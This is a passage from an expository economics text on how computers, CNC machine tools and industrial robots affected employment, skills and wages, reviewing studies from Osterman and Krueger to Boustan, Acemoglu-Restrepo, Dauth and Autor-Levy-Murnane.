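This result is consistent with the rapid growth of clerical work in the 1970s. The job losses Osterman found are relative to what would have happened with less computing, so an industry could add clerks every year and still employ fewer than it otherwise would have. The losses among managers are more surprising, because the public had mostly worried about clerks. *The Cosa Nostra of the Data Processing Industry* gives an account that fits these losses. It reports that managers resisted corporate computing more than ordinary workers did, because the new systems often affected managers' work most directly.

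Osterman proposed two ways computers could create clerical and managerial jobs. One is the productivity effect, in which lower costs lead a firm to produce more. The other is reorganisation. When information becomes cheap to collect and send, a company might decide to track every branch's sales each week, and then need people to gather the figures and act on them. Reorganisation would explain why managerial jobs returned along with clerical ones, and why they took time to return, since companies take years to change how they work.

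Other explanations could produce the same pattern:

- Firms may have left vacancies open during the changeover, as Weinberg's offices did, and filled some of them once the new system was working. Employment would dip and partly recover even if computers created no new demand for clerks.
- Firms may have expected too much of their computers, cut too many jobs and had to rehire.
- An industry might buy computers when business is poor and it needs to save on office costs, then hire again when business improves. The years 1972 to 1978 included a severe recession, which did not hit all industries equally.

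Sales data would help to choose between these explanations. If jobs came back because production became cheaper, output should have risen with employment. If they came back because firms reorganised, firms should have been employing more clerks and managers for the same output. If firms were only filling old vacancies, the rebound should have stopped once they had enough staff for the remaining work.

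Osterman's industry totals include any jobs lost at rivals of the firms that bought computers, which a study of only the buyers would miss. Such losses mattered in the case of the French robot adopters. The totals do leave out jobs in other industries, such as computer manufacturing and software. The National Academy of Sciences adds that Osterman did not count other kinds of jobs that computers created within the adopting firms, and that the net loss might have been smaller, or even zero, over a longer period.

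Nor can industry totals show whether the clerks who lost their jobs were the ones whom firms hired in the recovery.

### Forecasts in the mid-1980s

Clerical employment fell between 1981 and 1982, for the first time in 25 years apart from one year with unreliable data. In earlier recessions, factory jobs had declined while clerical jobs had kept growing, but more slowly. The fall coincided with both the arrival of word processors and desktop computers in offices and the deepest recession since the 1930s, so it was hard to tell which was responsible. Several groups of researchers tried to forecast what would happen next.

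The Bureau of Labor Statistics expected clerks to become a slightly smaller share of the staff in most industries, but it also expected the industries that employed many clerks to grow quickly. These two effects would roughly cancel out, so clerical jobs would grow about as fast as jobs in general.

Wassily Leontief and Faye Duchin of New York University were far more pessimistic. They modelled the effects of computer automation across the whole economy from 1963 to 2000, taking the Bureau's forecast of demand for goods and services as given. They worked out how much labour each industry would need to meet that demand once it had adopted particular computer technologies. They expected office technology to save much more labour than the Bureau did, so they projected that the same output would require far fewer clerks.

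David Roessner and colleagues focused on banking and insurance. They asked experts how office technology was likely to improve, divided clerical work into its basic functions, and estimated how long each function would take with the new equipment. They concluded that automation could displace as much as 40 percent of the two industries' 1980 clerical workforce by 2000. They assumed that firms would adopt the technology quickly and that clerical jobs would still consist of the same functions.

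Hunt and Hunt found "no persuasive evidence" that clerical jobs would decline significantly. They thought that both pessimistic forecasts exaggerated how much labour the technology would save and how quickly it would spread. They also objected to treating demand as fixed. If office automation were revolutionary, they argued, it would make banking and insurance cheaper, people would buy more of both, and firms would invent new services. Assuming that costs fall sharply but demand stays the same gives the result in the top row of the invoice firm's table, where doubling each clerk's output halves the number of clerks.

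They were right that this is inconsistent, but the effect could be quite small. The pessimists allowed demand to grow as incomes rose, and left out only the additional growth that lower prices would cause. Suppose clerks' pay is a quarter of an insurer's costs, and automation cuts the clerical labour in each policy by 40 percent. Even if the computers cost nothing, the price of a policy falls by only 10 percent. With an elasticity of demand of one, sales rise by about 11 percent, but the insurer would need a 67 percent rise to keep all its clerks.

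Ordinary growth could supply much of the rest, since 67 percent over 20 years is only about 2.6 percent a year. Something like this happened at Bell Canada, the telephone company, between 1952 and 1972. Denny and Fuss found, according to the National Academy of Sciences, that direct dialling of long-distance calls reduced the labour needed for each unit of output, especially among the least skilled. But output grew fast enough that employment still rose in the four occupations they studied. The disagreement about clerks therefore depended mainly on how much labour the new machines would save and how soon, and nobody had measured either well.

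Hunt and Hunt also found it reassuring that clerks worked in every part of the economy. This protects an occupation from the decline of any one industry, but much less from a technology like the word processor, which any office can buy.

The National Research Council's panel took a position between the two camps. It expected clerical employment to grow more slowly than before but not to fall sharply, and it expected most of the resulting unemployment to be temporary. It also calculated a "most plausible worst case", in which clerical jobs would increase by 2.0 million, or 10.5 percent, by 1995 while total employment grew by 22.2 percent. Between 1972 and 1982, clerical jobs had increased by 29 percent. Even in this worst case, clerical work would lose no more than two percentage points of its share of employment. (It did go on to lose share as personal computers spread.)

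The panel agreed with Hunt and Hunt that no collapse was coming, but this is not fully independent support, because the panel had asked them to review the trends and forecasts and they had commented on a draft of its report. The panel was also more worried than they were. It warned in its National Research Council report that its central conclusion was very uncertain, and it proposed stronger policies in case events turned out worse. It expected the slowdown to be hardest on minority women, older women, those with little education, and young people looking for a first job, for whom clerical work had long been one of the easiest ways into employment.

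## Computer-controlled machine tools and robots in factories

In the 1950s, machinists made metal parts from engineering drawings, controlling their machines by hand. On a lathe, which spins a piece of metal against a cutting tool, the machinist clamped the metal in place, chose the tool and the speed, and moved the tool along the right path with wheels and levers. In many factories, skilled workers set up the machine for each job and semi-skilled operators ran it.

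Under numerical control, a program listed the positions the tool should move to, and motors moved it there automatically. Someone still had to work out the path, but only once for each design, and could do so in an office.

### From the Air Force to cheap Japanese lathes

Engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) built the first numerically controlled machine tool in the early 1950s. The US Air Force paid for it because even skilled machinists struggled to make helicopter rotor parts precisely enough. According to Boustan and colleagues, the engineers drew on two technologies that had advanced during the Second World War: computers, which calculated the paths of shells, and servomechanisms, the motor systems that aimed guns at targets on radar.

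The MIT machine was precise and versatile but far too expensive for most factories. Commercial versions went on sale in the late 1950s, and the main buyers were aircraft makers. Much of the aircraft makers' revenue came from government contracts that covered their costs and added a profit, so they had less reason to worry about the price.

Japanese toolmakers designed much cheaper machines in the late 1960s, with government support. They left out the sensors that American machines used to check where the cutting edge was, and assumed that the tool had moved as instructed. This method was not accurate enough for aircraft but suited many other industries. In the mid-1970s, microprocessors replaced purpose-built circuits, making the machines even cheaper and more flexible, and the technology became known as computer numerical control (CNC). By 1981, Japan had more than 60 percent of the world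 market for CNC lathes, and the United States had about 10 percent.

The trade magazine American Machinist declared 1970 the year that "computer control arrives in force", and exhibitors showed more than 50 numerically controlled machines at that year's main trade show. Factories took much longer to change. Boustan and colleagues estimate that even in 1990, only about 25 percent of tools in the car industry and 38 percent in aircraft were computer-controlled.

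### The dispute over machinists' skill

In *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), Harry Braverman argued that managers use machinery to separate the planning of work from the doing of it. Workers who understand a whole job can set their own pace and are expensive to replace. With numerical control, programmers could do the planning while a lower-paid worker loaded the metal and watched the machine.

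The historian David Noble argued in *Forces of Production* (1984) that managers and engineers chose numerical control over an alternative called record-playback partly because record-playback would have left machinists in control of the work. With record-playback, which engineers had also developed, a machinist made the first part by hand while the machine recorded the movements, and the machine then repeated them.

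The Air Force's rotor parts count against this argument, because a recording can be no more precise than the machinist who makes it. The objection is much weaker for ordinary parts, which machinists were already making well.

Managers' motives are hard to establish decades later, but researchers can measure what happened to skill. Boustan, Choi and Clingingsmith (2022), in *Automation After the Assembly Line*, an early draft of their study, summarise three comparisons of plants that adopted computer-controlled equipment with plants that did not:

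- Keefe (1991) found that machine shops replaced skilled machinists with unskilled machine tenders.
- Doms, Dunne and Troske (1997) found that plants adding computer-assisted production did not hire more college graduates.
- Bartel, Ichniowski and Shaw (2007) surveyed personnel managers and found that plants with CNC tools required more skill of newly hired machine operators.

All three findings could be true of the same plant. Suppose a machine shop employs ten machinists, who each need 48 months of training, and ten tenders, who each need three. After buying CNC tools, it employs four machinists and 12 tenders, but the tenders now need nine months of training because they have to correct simple errors in programs. Keefe's approach would show a shift from skilled to unskilled occupations. Bartel and colleagues' approach would show a rise in the skill required of tenders, whose training had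 tripled. Average training per worker would fall from about 26 months to 19. If nobody in either job had a degree, the share of college graduates would not change, so education is a poor measure of skills learned on the shop floor.

The plants that bought the machines may also have differed from other plants beforehand, for example by being larger or better managed, and might have demanded more of new operators anyway. The valve makers that Bartel and colleagues studied changed their personnel practices along with their equipment, so it is harder to tell which change raised the requirements.

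Keefe's finding supports Braverman's claim that employers needed fewer craft workers. Bartel and colleagues' finding counts against the idea that the remaining jobs required no thought. But Braverman and Noble were mainly concerned with who controlled the work. Occupations, degrees and hiring requirements are only indirect evidence of that.

### From tool inventories to exposure

Comparing plants also does not show what happens to an industry as a whole. *Computerized Machine Tools and the Transformation of U.S. Manufacturing* (Boustan, Choi and Clingingsmith, 2025, published version) measured the effects on whole industries and local labour markets.

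The researchers' exposure measure uses a 1958 tool inventory from an *American Machinist* survey of about 23,000 metalworking plants. Only 5,560 plants replied, but they employed about 40 percent of the workers. The researchers grouped the plants into seven industries: aircraft, precision mechanisms, farm machinery, general industrial equipment, electronics, fabricated metals and motor vehicles.

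The computer-controlled share of Japanese, German and Italian machine tool exports was calculated as a running total since 1971, because factories keep their tools for years. Some types of tool switched to computer control much sooner than others. In 1985, 95 percent of Japan's lathe exports were computer-controlled, compared with half of its exports of grinding machines, which are harder to automate. German mechanical presses did not reach half until 2010. Aircraft makers owned many boring and milling machines, which switched early, so their exposure to computer control rose faster than carmakers'.

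Boustan and colleagues left American toolmakers out of their analysis because those firms might have been responding to the needs of American factories. The same could be true of Japanese toolmakers, since the United States bought about 40 percent of Japan's machine tool exports. The researchers reply that Japanese toolmakers developed their computer-controlled machines for small manufacturers at home and treated exports as secondary until they had a technological lead.

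### Effects on seven metalworking industries

The table shows the estimated effects of a ten-point rise in exposure, which is roughly the difference between aircraft and motor vehicles in 1990. The estimates come from the study's June 2024 revision, and the margins of error are calculated from the standard errors that Boustan and colleagues report.

| Outcome | Estimated change | 95 percent margin of error |
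|---|---|---|
| Annual capital spending | +14 log points | −1 to +28 |
| Value added per worker | +9 log points | +4 to +14 |
| Labour share | −1.6 percentage points | −3.1 to −0.1 |
| Production workers | −12 log points | −19 to −5 |
| Other employees | −5 log points | −14 to +4 |
| Total employment | −6 log points | −14 to +2 |
| Men who did not finish high school | −23 log points | −38 to −9 |
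| Men with only a high school diploma | −15 log points | −27 to −3 |
| Men with some college education | −8 log points | −20 to +4 |
| Men with a college degree | +17 log points | 0 to +34 |

Productivity rose and production jobs fell in every alternative version of the calculation. The effect on total employment is much less certain. The main estimate is consistent with no change, but when the researchers leave out precision mechanisms, the most exposed industry, total employment falls by about 19 percent (21 log points). The gain for college graduates also disappears, though men with less education still lost more jobs than graduates did.

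The margins of error are probably too narrow as well. The calculation uses 280 observations, but these come from the same seven industries over 40 years, and an industry's employment usually changes little from one year to the next.

The 2022 draft had reached the opposite conclusion about total employment. In that version, a ten-point rise in exposure increased an industry's employment by 25 percent and its employment of college graduates by 86 percent, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary, *Labor Market Effects of Machine Tool Automation*. The reversal may be partly because the draft used the computer-controlled share of each year's exports instead of the running total. Since the result for total employment is so sensitive to these choices, the study is weak evidence that CNC tools either created or destroyed metalworking jobs overall. It is better evidence that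 they reduced demand for less-educated workers, whose employment fell in both versions.

### Other jobs in the same places

Boustan and colleagues next compared 722 commuting zones between 1970 and 2000. A zone's exposure depended on how many of its workers were in each of the seven industries in 1970. Seattle and Detroit both relied on heavy manufacturing, for example, but Seattle made aircraft and so was more exposed than Detroit, which made cars.

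When exposure rose by three points more in one zone than in another, which was a typical difference, the share of the population working in metal manufacturing fell by 3.2 points more. Employment in manufacturing as a whole fell by only about 0.35 points, because other kinds of factory added jobs. Men also gained jobs in wholesale and retail trade. Total employment hardly changed for men and rose slightly for women.

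Factories that cut wood or plastics could take on workers because they adopted CNC several decades later. Both materials were harder for a programmed machine to cut, because wood is irregular and plastics respond differently to heat.

Controlling for imports from China and Mexico barely changes the estimated loss of metalworking jobs, so the loss is not simply a result of foreign competition. Allowing for growth in factory jobs before 1970 also makes little difference. This check matters because the more exposed zones had been gaining factory jobs faster than others, so some of their later decline could have been a return to normal.

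The estimated size of the loss is harder to believe. The researchers attribute about two-thirds of the average zone's decline in metalworking to CNC tools, but the averages listed with their results imply a loss of 5.1 points from CNC alone, more than the actual decline of 3.0. Either metalworking would have grown considerably without the new tools, or the comparison between zones exaggerates the tools' effect.

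The new jobs did not necessarily go to displaced machinists, since many workers in a zone's plastics factories in 2000 would have been children when CNC tools arrived.

### Union members and the return to school

About 45 percent of metalworkers belonged to a union in the early 1970s. A ten-point rise in exposure reduced the number of non-union jobs in an industry by 16 log points, but the estimated change in union jobs was close to zero.

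Unions could have achieved this by delaying the machines or by bargaining over their effects on workers. Boustan and colleagues think bargaining is more likely. After a 1950 agreement between General Motors and the United Auto Workers, American industrial unions generally accepted new technology in exchange for job protection and other benefits. When General Motors prepared to install CNC tools at its plant in Linden, New Jersey, in 1984, the union negotiated job guarantees, as well as payments for workers who agreed to leave, rather than opposing the tools.

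This example shows how a union could protect its members, but the industry figures don't establish that unions generally did. The estimate for union jobs has a margin of error of about 16 log points, so the true effect could have been nearly as bad as the estimate for non-union jobs. Unionised firms may also have differed from other firms in ways that protected their workers.

Some metalworkers went back to school. Among men without a bachelor's degree whose current or most recent job was in metal manufacturing, about 5 percent were enrolled in college in an average year. A ten-point rise in exposure increased that share by 2.5 percentage points, and about half of the increase was in full-time study for four-year degrees. The number of people completing courses related to CNC also grew quickly in the 1970s. Most of these men did not enrol, however, and it is not clear from enrolment figures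 whether those who did found better jobs.

### Industrial robots in the United States

Computer-controlled (CNC) machine tools cut and shape parts. Industrial robots mostly do later work, such as welding, painting, assembly and packing. The International Federation of Robotics, an industry association, defines a robot as a machine that is automatically controlled, reprogrammable and able to do several tasks, which excludes a conveyor belt because it has only one purpose.

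The number of industrial robots in the United States and western Europe quadrupled between 1993 and 2007. Carmakers used 38 percent of them, and electronics firms 15 percent. The United States gained about one robot for every thousand workers.

Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated how robots affected local jobs, with a method much like the one Boustan and colleagues later used. They measured how quickly each industry adopted robots in five European countries that were ahead of the United States, then assigned those increases to American commuting zones according to each zone's industries in 1970. They estimated that each robot reduced employment in a commuting zone by about six jobs, or by 3.3 nationally after allowing for benefits elsewhere.

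The local figure of six jobs lost per robot includes jobs that disappeared because displaced workers had less to spend, so it does not mean that one robot does the work of six people. The researchers found losses in shops, construction and personal services as well as in factories. They found no similar losses from investment in other computer equipment or in machinery generally. This fits the view that the harm comes from machines taking over people's tasks, not from firms using more equipment.

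Zones more exposed to robots did not do worse than others between 1970 and 1990, and the results do not depend on the car industry. An unrelated slump that hit the same industries in several countries could still have distorted the results. But the industries that added robots were mostly not the ones facing the most competition from China and Mexico.

Robots reduced total local employment, while CNC tools apparently did not. Boustan and colleagues suggest that this is because CNC tools raised productivity more and so created more work elsewhere. They infer this mainly from the job totals, so it is a possible explanation rather than a separate finding. Unions were also much weaker by the time robots spread, and only about 10 percent of metalworkers belonged to one in 2010.

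### Germany's robots and its young workers

German factories had far more robots per worker than American ones. *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2021) applied Acemoglu and Restrepo's method to 402 German regions between 1994 and 2014. It used social security records to follow people from job to job.

The estimated effect on total employment was close to zero. Each additional robot removed about 1.7 manufacturing jobs, but about two jobs appeared in other sectors. The margins of error for both figures include zero, so the offsetting gain is less certain than the small overall effect. The range for total employment runs from a loss of about 1.9 jobs per robot to a gain of 2.5, which excludes a loss as large as the local one in the United States.

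Most of the new jobs were in business services, such as computing, cleaning and security. Some may have been existing work that manufacturers outsourced. If a car plant hands its cleaning to a contractor, the statistics show a manufacturing job lost and a service job gained, even though the work is the same. Dauth and colleagues acknowledge that automation may have encouraged this outsourcing.

The records also show who accounted for the decline in manufacturing. The figures below are for one more robot per thousand workers.

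| Group of workers | Contribution to manufacturing employment in 2014 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Still at the factory where they worked in 1994 | +0.17 |
| In manufacturing in 1994, but now at another factory | −0.25 |
| Started their careers after 1994 | −0.25 |
| In another sector of the same region in 1994 | −0.05 |
| In another region in 1994 | 0.00 |
| Not employed in 1994 | −0.09 |
| Total | −0.47 |

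Robots made workers more likely to stay at the factory where they already worked. About three-quarters of this increase came from people who changed occupation within the factory, typically to less routine and better-paid work. Employers may have valued their knowledge of the factory, or found it too expensive to dismiss them. Workers who had to leave found it harder to get another manufacturing job and generally lost earnings, while those who stayed gained.

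More than half of the net decline came from young people who never entered manufacturing. Service employers took on more of them, and in regions with more robots a larger share went to university instead of doing an apprenticeship, so they did not necessarily end up worse off. American telephone companies had also automated partly by hiring fewer young women, but their existing operators lost their jobs too.

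Dauth and colleagues then divided the regions by union membership in 1993. Where membership was above the median, one more robot per thousand workers reduced manufacturing employment by 0.26 percent, compared with 0.75 percent elsewhere. The increase in workers staying at their original factory was also twice as large in the more unionised regions.

The estimated loss of manufacturing jobs for young people was also smaller in these regions, which suggests that strong unions did not protect their members at the expense of newcomers. As in the American CNC study, the estimates are imprecise, and the researchers warn that the regions may have differed in other ways. The agreement between the two studies makes it more plausible that unions reduced job losses, but neither study can separate the effect of unions from that of other features of the places and industries where they were strong.

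Exports may be another reason for Germany's better results. Only robots in car factories accounted for the gain in service jobs. German carmakers sell many of their cars abroad, so lower costs could bring them many new customers without taking sales from other German firms.

### Why firms with robots grow while others shrink

Firms that install robots usually hire more people. *Robots and Firms* (Koch, Manuylov and Smolka, 2021) followed Spanish manufacturers from 1990 to 2016. According to VoxEU's summary of the research, also titled *Robots and firms*, output at adopting firms rose by 20 to 25 percent within four years and employment by around 10 percent. *Robots and Work*, a study of American manufacturing plants between 2010 and 2022, reports a 15 percent rise in employment at plants that adopted robots, relative to similar plants that did not.

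Some of this growth would have happened without robots. Koch and colleagues found that firms that were already doing better were more likely to adopt robots. Acemoglu et al. (2025), in a study of the Netherlands, point out that adopters often follow different trends from other firms even before they adopt.

Even when robots do cause a firm's growth, the industry can lose jobs. Suppose two firms each employ 100 people to make 1,000 metal brackets a day. Firm A installs robots that cut the labour needed for each bracket by 40 percent, and it lowers its price. Most of Firm B's customers switch to Firm A, but the lower price increases total bracket sales only slightly.

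| | Brackets a day before | Workers before | Brackets a day after | Workers after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A, with robots | 1,000 | 100 | 1,800 | 108 |
| Firm B, without robots | 1,000 | 100 | 300 | 30 |
| Both firms | 2,000 | 200 | 2,100 | 138 |

Firm A has eight more workers, but the industry has 62 fewer. Demand for one firm's brackets responds strongly to its price because customers can easily switch suppliers, while total demand for brackets responds much less to price.

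A region that contains both firms can lose jobs in the same way, and its shops then lose sales because the 62 people spend less. If Firm B is abroad, however, the country with the robots gains eight jobs and all the losses are abroad.

Something like this may explain the results of *What Are the Labor and Product Market Effects of Automation?* (Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, 2021), which studied French manufacturing from 1995 to 2017. To separate the effect of machines from the effect of growing sales, the study looked at firms whose foreign equipment suppliers had become more productive, which gave those firms a reason to buy more. A 10 percent increase in automation raised a firm's employment by about 4 percent and reduced employment at its competitors. Yet a 10 percent increase across a whole industry raised that industry's employment by about 10 percent. This gain was clear only in industries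 facing strong import competition, with no significant effect in more sheltered ones.

Aghion and colleagues counted nearly all industrial equipment as automation, while the negative industry-wide result that Acemoglu and colleagues found was for French robots alone, so the two findings do not necessarily conflict. Robots account for less than 0.3 percent of all spending on equipment, according to an estimate that Aghion and colleagues cite. Much of the other equipment probably replaced older machines or let firms expand without changing how they worked. The labour share fell at French firms that adopted robots but stayed the same in Aghion and colleagues' study, which is consistent with most of the equipment displacing few workers.

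Studies of robots disagree about the industry as a whole too. In *Robots and Work*, gains at adopting plants and losses at others roughly cancel out. The studies agree more about firms without robots, which lost jobs to adopters in the French, Spanish and American studies. Adopters do not always grow. Boustan and colleagues note that researchers in the Netherlands found workers being displaced even at firms that automated.

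Aghion and colleagues conclude that a country that limits automation to protect jobs could instead lose them to foreign competitors. This is a reasonable warning for a single country whose rivals are automating, but it does not follow that all countries can gain jobs this way at once, because a sale that one country's factories win from another's does not increase total sales.

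## Whether computers raised the pay of the people who used them

The studies of machine tools and robots mostly compare industries, places and firms. Office computers let economists compare individuals, because by the mid-1980s some workers used one and others in similar jobs did not. The share of American workers who used a computer at work rose from a quarter in 1984 to more than a third in 1989 and nearly half in 1993, according to NBER's *How Has Computer Use Changed the Labor Market?*

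Pay was becoming more unequal at the same time. American college graduates earned 38 percent more than high school graduates in 1979 and 55 percent more in 1989. Many economists suspected that computers were partly responsible, but most of their evidence came from whole industries and could not show whether computer users earned more.

### Krueger's estimate

Krueger (1993), in *How Computers Have Changed the Wage Structure*, used a large US household survey that asked about computer use in October 1984 and October 1989. Each year's sample had about 13,300 workers whose pay was known. Computer users were better educated than other workers and more likely to have white-collar jobs, so Krueger compared them with non-users who were like them in more and more ways. The detailed figures below come from Krueger's 1991 working paper, which has the same main results.

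| What the comparison holds constant | Premium in 1984 | Premium in 1989 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 31.8% | 38.4% |
| Education, experience, sex, race, union membership and similar traits | 18.5% | 20.6% |
| The same, plus 8 broad occupations | 15.0% | 17.6% |
| The same traits, plus 44 narrower occupations | 11.3% | 13.9% |
| The same, plus 48 industries | 9.0% | 11.4% |

Krueger's overall estimate was a premium of 10 to 15 percent. No row is clearly best. Someone who learns to use a computer may move into a better-paid occupation, and comparing people only within occupations would miss that gain. But the premium shrinks with almost every added control, which suggests it might have shrunk further if the survey had recorded more about each person.

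Krueger tried several ways of checking whether computer users would have earned more anyway:

- People who used a computer only at work earned about 18 log points more than people who used none. Those who used one only at home earned 7 log points more, so an interest in computers did not seem to explain most of the premium.
- Among secretaries, the premium was 6 percent in 1984 and 9 percent in 1989.
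- In a separate survey of 4,684 young workers who had stopped their education after high school, the premium was about 11 log points. Taking account of their test scores, school grades and parents' education hardly changed it.

Krueger also telephoned agencies that supplied temporary secretaries, and 83 agencies answered at least some of his questions. Nearly all said that employers would pay more for computer skills. The typical rate they quoted was $12.77 an hour for a secretary with such skills and $9.14 for an otherwise identical secretary without them. About three in five agencies trained secretaries before sending them out, almost always at the agency's expense. Krueger took this as a sign that the skills were valuable. It also suggests that they were quick to learn, in which case they should not earn a large premium for long.

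Graduates were more likely than other workers to use computers, and the difference grew during the 1980s. A premium for computer use would therefore widen the pay gap between graduates and everyone else. An extra year of education went with about 7.6 percent higher pay in 1984 and 8.6 percent in 1989, an increase of about one percentage point. When Krueger held computer use constant, the increase was only 0.64 points, which implies that computers accounted for 37 percent of it. That share rose to about 50 percent when he allowed the premium to be larger for people with more education. He concluded that computers explained between a third and a half of the rise in the return to education.

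This calculation works only if computers caused the premium, and Krueger's own data gave reason to doubt that. The computer use associated with the highest pay was email, and he thought this was probably because senior executives used it. If so, using email was a sign of having a well-paid job rather than the cause of the higher pay.

### Pencils, telephones and sitting down

*The Returns to Computer Use Revisited* (DiNardo and Pischke, 1997) examined this problem using three large surveys of German workers. The wage premium for using a computer was very similar in Germany and the United States. But there were also large premiums for using a calculator, a telephone, or a pen or pencil, and people who sat down at work earned more too.

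Almost anyone can use a pencil, so employers have no reason to pay extra for that skill. The pencil premium must come from the kind of people who use pencils at work, or the kind of jobs they have. A computer premium could arise in the same way. Suppose a company has 100 office workers who earn $20 an hour and 100 factory workers who earn $16, and no tool affects anyone's pay.

| Tool | Office workers who use it | Factory workers who use it | Average pay of users | Average pay of others | Apparent premium |
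|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer | 80 | 10 | $19.56 | $16.73 | 17% |
| Pencil | 95 | 30 | $19.04 | $16.27 | 17% |

A researcher who knew which people worked in the office could easily correct this mistake. It is much harder to correct for differences within an occupation, such as which bookkeeper the manager trusts with the most important accounts. If that bookkeeper also gets the first computer, a survey will show a pay premium that the computer did not cause.

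DiNardo and Pischke showed that Krueger's method can produce a large premium where there is no real effect, so the size of the computer premium is poor evidence of how computers affected pay. The German results do not prove that computer skills were worthless, because computers could have raised pay even if pencils were simply used more in well-paid jobs.

*Computers and the Wage Structure* gives two more reasons for doubt. First, Krueger's premium implies that learning to use a computer was worth about two years of schooling, which seems unlikely for skills such as word processing. Second, most of the growth in American pay inequality after 1979 came in the early 1980s, when relatively few people had computers at work.

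*The Returns to Pencil Use Revisited* used a later wave of the same German survey and found that the wage premium for pencil use had disappeared. This weakens the comparison between pencils and computers, at least for later years. But perhaps pencil use was no longer a good sign of a desk job once most desks had a computer.

### The same workers before and after

A better test is to follow people and see whether their pay rises when they start using a computer. This removes the effect of any lasting quality, such as intelligence or diligence, that already made them well paid.

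In *New Technologies, Wages, and Worker Selection*, Entorf, Gollac and Kramarz (1999) used French records that linked workers to their employers. Computer users earned 15 to 20 percent more than non-users, much as in the United States and Germany. But they were already better paid before they got computers, and using one raised their pay by only about 2 percent.

Errors in the data could make this estimate too low. If someone wrongly reports using a computer one year and correctly reports not using one the next, giving up a computer appears to have had no effect on their pay. In an earlier version of the study, Entorf and colleagues allowed for such errors and still found a gain of no more than 4 percent. They also found that computer users were less likely to lose their jobs, unless bad business conditions lasted too long.

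Oosterbeek and Ponce (2009) got a different result in urban Ecuador, where computer users earned up to 67 percent more than non-users. Pay rose by about 10 percent on average for people who started using a computer, but didn't rise for people who started using desk materials. This difference is evidence against the pencil objection and suggests that computer use itself caused some of the premium in Ecuador.

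Even 10 percent could be too high, because if a worker got a computer along with a promotion, the raise would still appear to come from the computer. Computer skills may also have been scarcer in Ecuador, or French employers may have had less freedom to reward them. In Krueger's data, the premium was 20 percent for non-union workers but only 8 percent for union members. Most of the raw premium came from selection in both countries. The French evidence makes it doubtful that hands-on computer use explained a third or more of the rise in the return to education, though it cannot settle the question for the United States.

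Computers may still have had a considerable effect on wages. If software does a clerk's calculations, the firm may need fewer clerks and may pay more for the judgement of a manager who never uses a computer. Comparing the pay of computer users and non-users would miss both changes.

### The routine-task theory

In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) started from what computers could do instead of who used them. Computers could then take over only routine tasks, because a programmer had to write every rule they followed.

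People do many things without being able to state the rules they follow. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote, "We can know more than we can tell." A driver can steer through city traffic but could not write instructions that would let a machine do it. Such tasks are nonroutine in this theory, even when most adults find them easy.

| | Routine tasks | Nonroutine tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Record-keeping, calculation, repetitive customer service. Computers replace people. | Diagnosis, legal writing, selling, managing. Computers make people more productive. |
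| Physical work | Sorting, repetitive assembly. Computers replace people. | Cleaning, truck driving. Computers have little effect. |

Computers help with nonroutine information tasks because those tasks use the results of routine ones. For example, a lawyer who can search thousands of cases in a few minutes can write a better argument.

The model behind the theory leaves out nonroutine physical work and treats output as

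output = (routine labour + computers)^(1 − β) × (nonroutine labour)^β

where β is a number between zero and one that gives the importance of nonroutine tasks. Computers and routine labour are added together because either can do the routine tasks. Nonroutine labour multiplies the result, so having more routine work done makes each hour of nonroutine work more valuable.

Firms will not pay people more for routine work than it costs to have a computer do it, so when computing becomes cheaper, pay for routine work falls by the same percentage. Suppose β is one half and computing becomes 10 percent cheaper. Pay for routine work falls by 10 percent, and pay for nonroutine work rises by 11 percent. A clerk who could have earned $20 an hour in routine work or $18 in nonroutine work can now earn $18 in routine work or $20 in nonroutine work, so she changes jobs and still earns $20. A colleague who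 could have earned $20 in routine work or $10 in nonroutine work can now earn $18 or about $11, so he stays in routine work and his pay falls to $18.

### Measuring tasks from job descriptions

To test the theory, Autor and colleagues needed to know what people did at work. They used the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, in which US Department of Labor examiners had rated more than 12,000 jobs, partly by visiting workplaces. They chose one rating for each kind of task and combined the ratings with data on how many people worked in each occupation between 1960 and 1998.

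The ratings had no natural units, so the researchers converted them to percentiles. The average for each task was 50 in 1960, and a higher number in a later year means more people had jobs that relied heavily on that task.

| Kind of task | Rating that represents it | Change in average, 1970–98 |
|---|---|---|
| Nonroutine analytic | Mathematical reasoning | +6.8 |
| Nonroutine interactive | Directing, controlling and planning | +11.5 |
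| Routine cognitive | Working to set limits, tolerances or standards | −8.7 |
| Routine manual | Finger dexterity | −4.3 |
| Nonroutine manual | Coordination of eye, hand and foot | −4.9 |

Both kinds of routine work had been growing in the 1960s. From the 1970s on, work shifted towards nonroutine information tasks, mostly within industries and fastest in those that adopted computers most quickly. The researchers found no significant link between computer adoption and this shift in the 1960s, before computers were common, so the later shift probably didn't just continue an older trend.

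The theory also correctly predicted that industries with more routine work would use computers more. In industries where the routine share of work was ten percentage points higher in 1960, the share of workers using computers in 1997 was about 13 percentage points higher on average. But routine work in 1960 explained only about a tenth of the variation in computer use between industries.

These figures assume that each occupation's tasks stayed the same. The examiners had re-rated many jobs between 1977 and 1991, so the researchers could drop that assumption. Occupations that gained more computers had shifted away from routine information tasks and towards nonroutine ones. Routine manual work showed no such shift.

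The study's general pattern is more trustworthy than any particular number in it. The weakest part is the choice of ratings, since the examiners did not have this theory in mind. Surgeons, for example, need finger dexterity, but their work is hardly routine. When the researchers tried broader combinations of ratings, the changes mostly went in the same direction. But the link between computers and routine information work was statistically significant only in the 1990s, and the link with interactive work already appeared in the 1960s.

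### How much of the demand for graduates the theory explains

The number of American graduates and their relative pay both rose after 1980. A larger supply would normally push pay down, so employers' demand for graduates must have grown faster than the supply. *Computing Inequality* (Autor, Katz and Krueger, 1998) found that most of this growth in demand came from industries hiring a more educated workforce, particularly after 1970, rather than from the expansion of industries that already employed many graduates.

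Autor, Levy and Murnane estimated how much of the growth in demand for graduates their theory could explain. They measured how the share of graduates in an industry or occupation varied with its mix of tasks. From this they predicted how many more graduates employers would want as tasks changed, and compared the prediction with the estimated growth in demand.

The share of the growth that computers explain depends heavily on what the calculation includes. If it counts only the task changes that result from people moving between occupations, computers explain only 20 to 25 percent of the growth between 1970 and 1998. They explain 60 to 90 percent of the growth between 1980 and 1998 if changes inside occupations are also counted. The article's summary gives 60 percent for 1970 to 1998, whereas a 2001 draft by Autor and colleagues put it at 30 to 40 percent.

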